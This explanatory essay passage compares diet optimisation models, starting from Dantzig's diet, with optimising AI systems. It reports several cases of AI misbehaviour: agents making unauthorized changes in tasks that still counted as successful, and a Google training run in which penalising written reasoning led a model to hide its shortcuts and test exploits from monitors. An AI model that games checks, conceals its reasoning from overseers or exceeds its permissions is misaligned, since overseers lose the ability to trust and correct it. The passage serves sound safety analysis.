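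One commenter on the Arbital entry agreed that such patches would fail but doubted that this was a reason to worry. The commenter thought hardly any sensible researcher would build an advanced AI to maximize a simple goal minus a list of exceptions, because that approach is obviously hopeless. The reply was that other designs may also turn out to search for the highest score once somebody works out the details. Modern AI training gives some support to both sides. Developers don't usually write down goals like "happiness", but a learned reward model is still a proxy, and developers have had to correct for the ways policies exploit it.

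### Is Dantzig's diet a reassuring precedent?

People have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from Dantzig's experiment. In an online discussion that began in 2019, one writer used it to question the worry that AI will pursue easily measured goals long after they stop matching what people want. Dantzig had a powerful new method, tried it on his own diet, and stopped when the results were absurd. The writer argued that people usually treat new methods this way: they try them on everything, quickly notice where they don't work, and rarely do much harm. People went on caring about love, honor and justice after computers arrived, though someone in 1950 might have feared that computers would make them forget about these things because nobody can calculate them.

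The writer accepted that AI with general intelligence could be different. But trouble from easily measured goals was supposed to appear gradually, well before such AI existed, and the writer saw no particular sign of it by the end of the 2010s.

One reply was that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he and Anne could ignore, so they could try out the method at almost no risk. A system that learns by acting has to affect something before anyone finds out how it behaves, and its mistakes can be harder to notice than a diet that includes 500 gallons of vinegar. Another commenter thought no past technology was a good guide because the worry was about a future in which AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent of it.

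Commenters also offered possible evidence that the problem had already begun. One pointed to concerns about bias, since nobody can directly measure whether an algorithm is fair. Another cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has argued that social media algorithms change their users to get more clicks, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. If that is right, it is a much worse precedent than Dantzig's, since the users didn't notice and stop. However, it is hard to establish how much the algorithms caused such changes.

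The history of diet models gives some support to those who are less reassured. The US government's formula assigned coffee to infants, an absurd optimum that USDA kept until 2021 although an internal review had faulted it in 2006. Households that received food benefits couldn't reject the calculation as the Dantzigs could reject a menu. They saw only the benefit amount, and couldn't tell from it that anything was wrong with the diet used to calculate it.

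Recent tests of AI agents also show that errors can be easy to miss. In the office tasks, some runs that counted as successful included unauthorized changes, which someone who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed.

The economist Timothy Taylor drew a more moderate lesson in 2025 on his blog, Conversable Economist. Computers, and now AI, solve the problem people state, which may leave out things that seemed too obvious to mention. The results can be deeply flawed even when they aren't as ridiculous as Dantzig's. Taylor advises people to keep judging the results and to add limits where necessary. He still thinks the calculations are useful for suggesting options nobody would otherwise have considered.

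This fits what happened better than the 2019 version, in which Dantzig gave up on the computer and ate a common-sense diet. The diet that worked drew on the computer's suggestions. Taylor's advice depends on having someone like Anne, who could tell what was wrong with a menu as soon as she heard it. Few people can judge a long computer program that quickly, and an agent that acts thousands of times a day would have to wait for someone to judge each action.

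### What makes diets easier

A diet model's variables are all known, and there are few enough that a modeller can print the whole solution on a few pages. Stigler's model had 77 foods, and the German model had 255 food groups. A language model that writes 100 words, choosing each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers, so its developers can inspect only a tiny sample. Impact penalties are also difficult because nobody has a complete list of the things in the world that an agent could change.

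Most diet problems are also convex, so a solver can find the best solution and prove that there is no better one. If no diet meets the requirements, it can prove that too. The KL objective is convex when the unknowns are the probabilities of each answer, which is why the best policy has a simple formula. But developers can't set those probabilities directly. They adjust billions of parameters in a neural network, and the problem isn't convex in those parameters. Training may stop some way from the best policy, and two runs with the same reward and penalty can produce different behavior. An odd diet can be traced to the objective, the constraints or the data, but a model's odd behavior may also come from the training process.

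Time also matters less in diets. A diet model produces one plan, which has no effect until people decide to follow it. An agent chooses again after every step, in a situation its earlier steps helped create. Small departures can add up, as they did for the simulated insulin pump, and one unusual action can make the next look normal. Changing a diet in stages, with each new diet as the baseline for the next, raises a similar problem, but each stage lasts for years and a new survey can show what people are eating.

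Finally, foods don't change when someone measures or limits them. Bran contains the same nutrients whether or not Dantzig caps it. A model in training, however, changes in response to whatever its developers penalize, and those changes can affect the evidence they use to monitor it.

Google found an example in a model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Developers can read such reasoning to see whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

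During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, so that every 100 at the beginning became 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned would fall from 89 to 80, while the number of unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned ones would see a 10 percent drop even though the total had risen, and one who searched for suspicious words would see a much larger drop.

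In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts in the original run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, because models can learn those during ordinary training. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

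The closest equivalent in nutrition is what people report eating. Patients whose doctor criticizes them for eating sweets may report fewer without eating fewer. The researchers in the Swedish school trial told pupils as little as possible about the new menu for a related reason. Tastes can also change along with a diet. Baungaard and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether people who start eating more chicken would come to prefer rice to bread, while diet models generally assume that eating patterns remain stable.

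These reactions come from the people who eat the food, and a modeller can often avoid them by weighing leftovers or checking shop sales. AI developers have to keep some measurements out of training, or the model may learn to score well on them without improving at what they are meant to measure.
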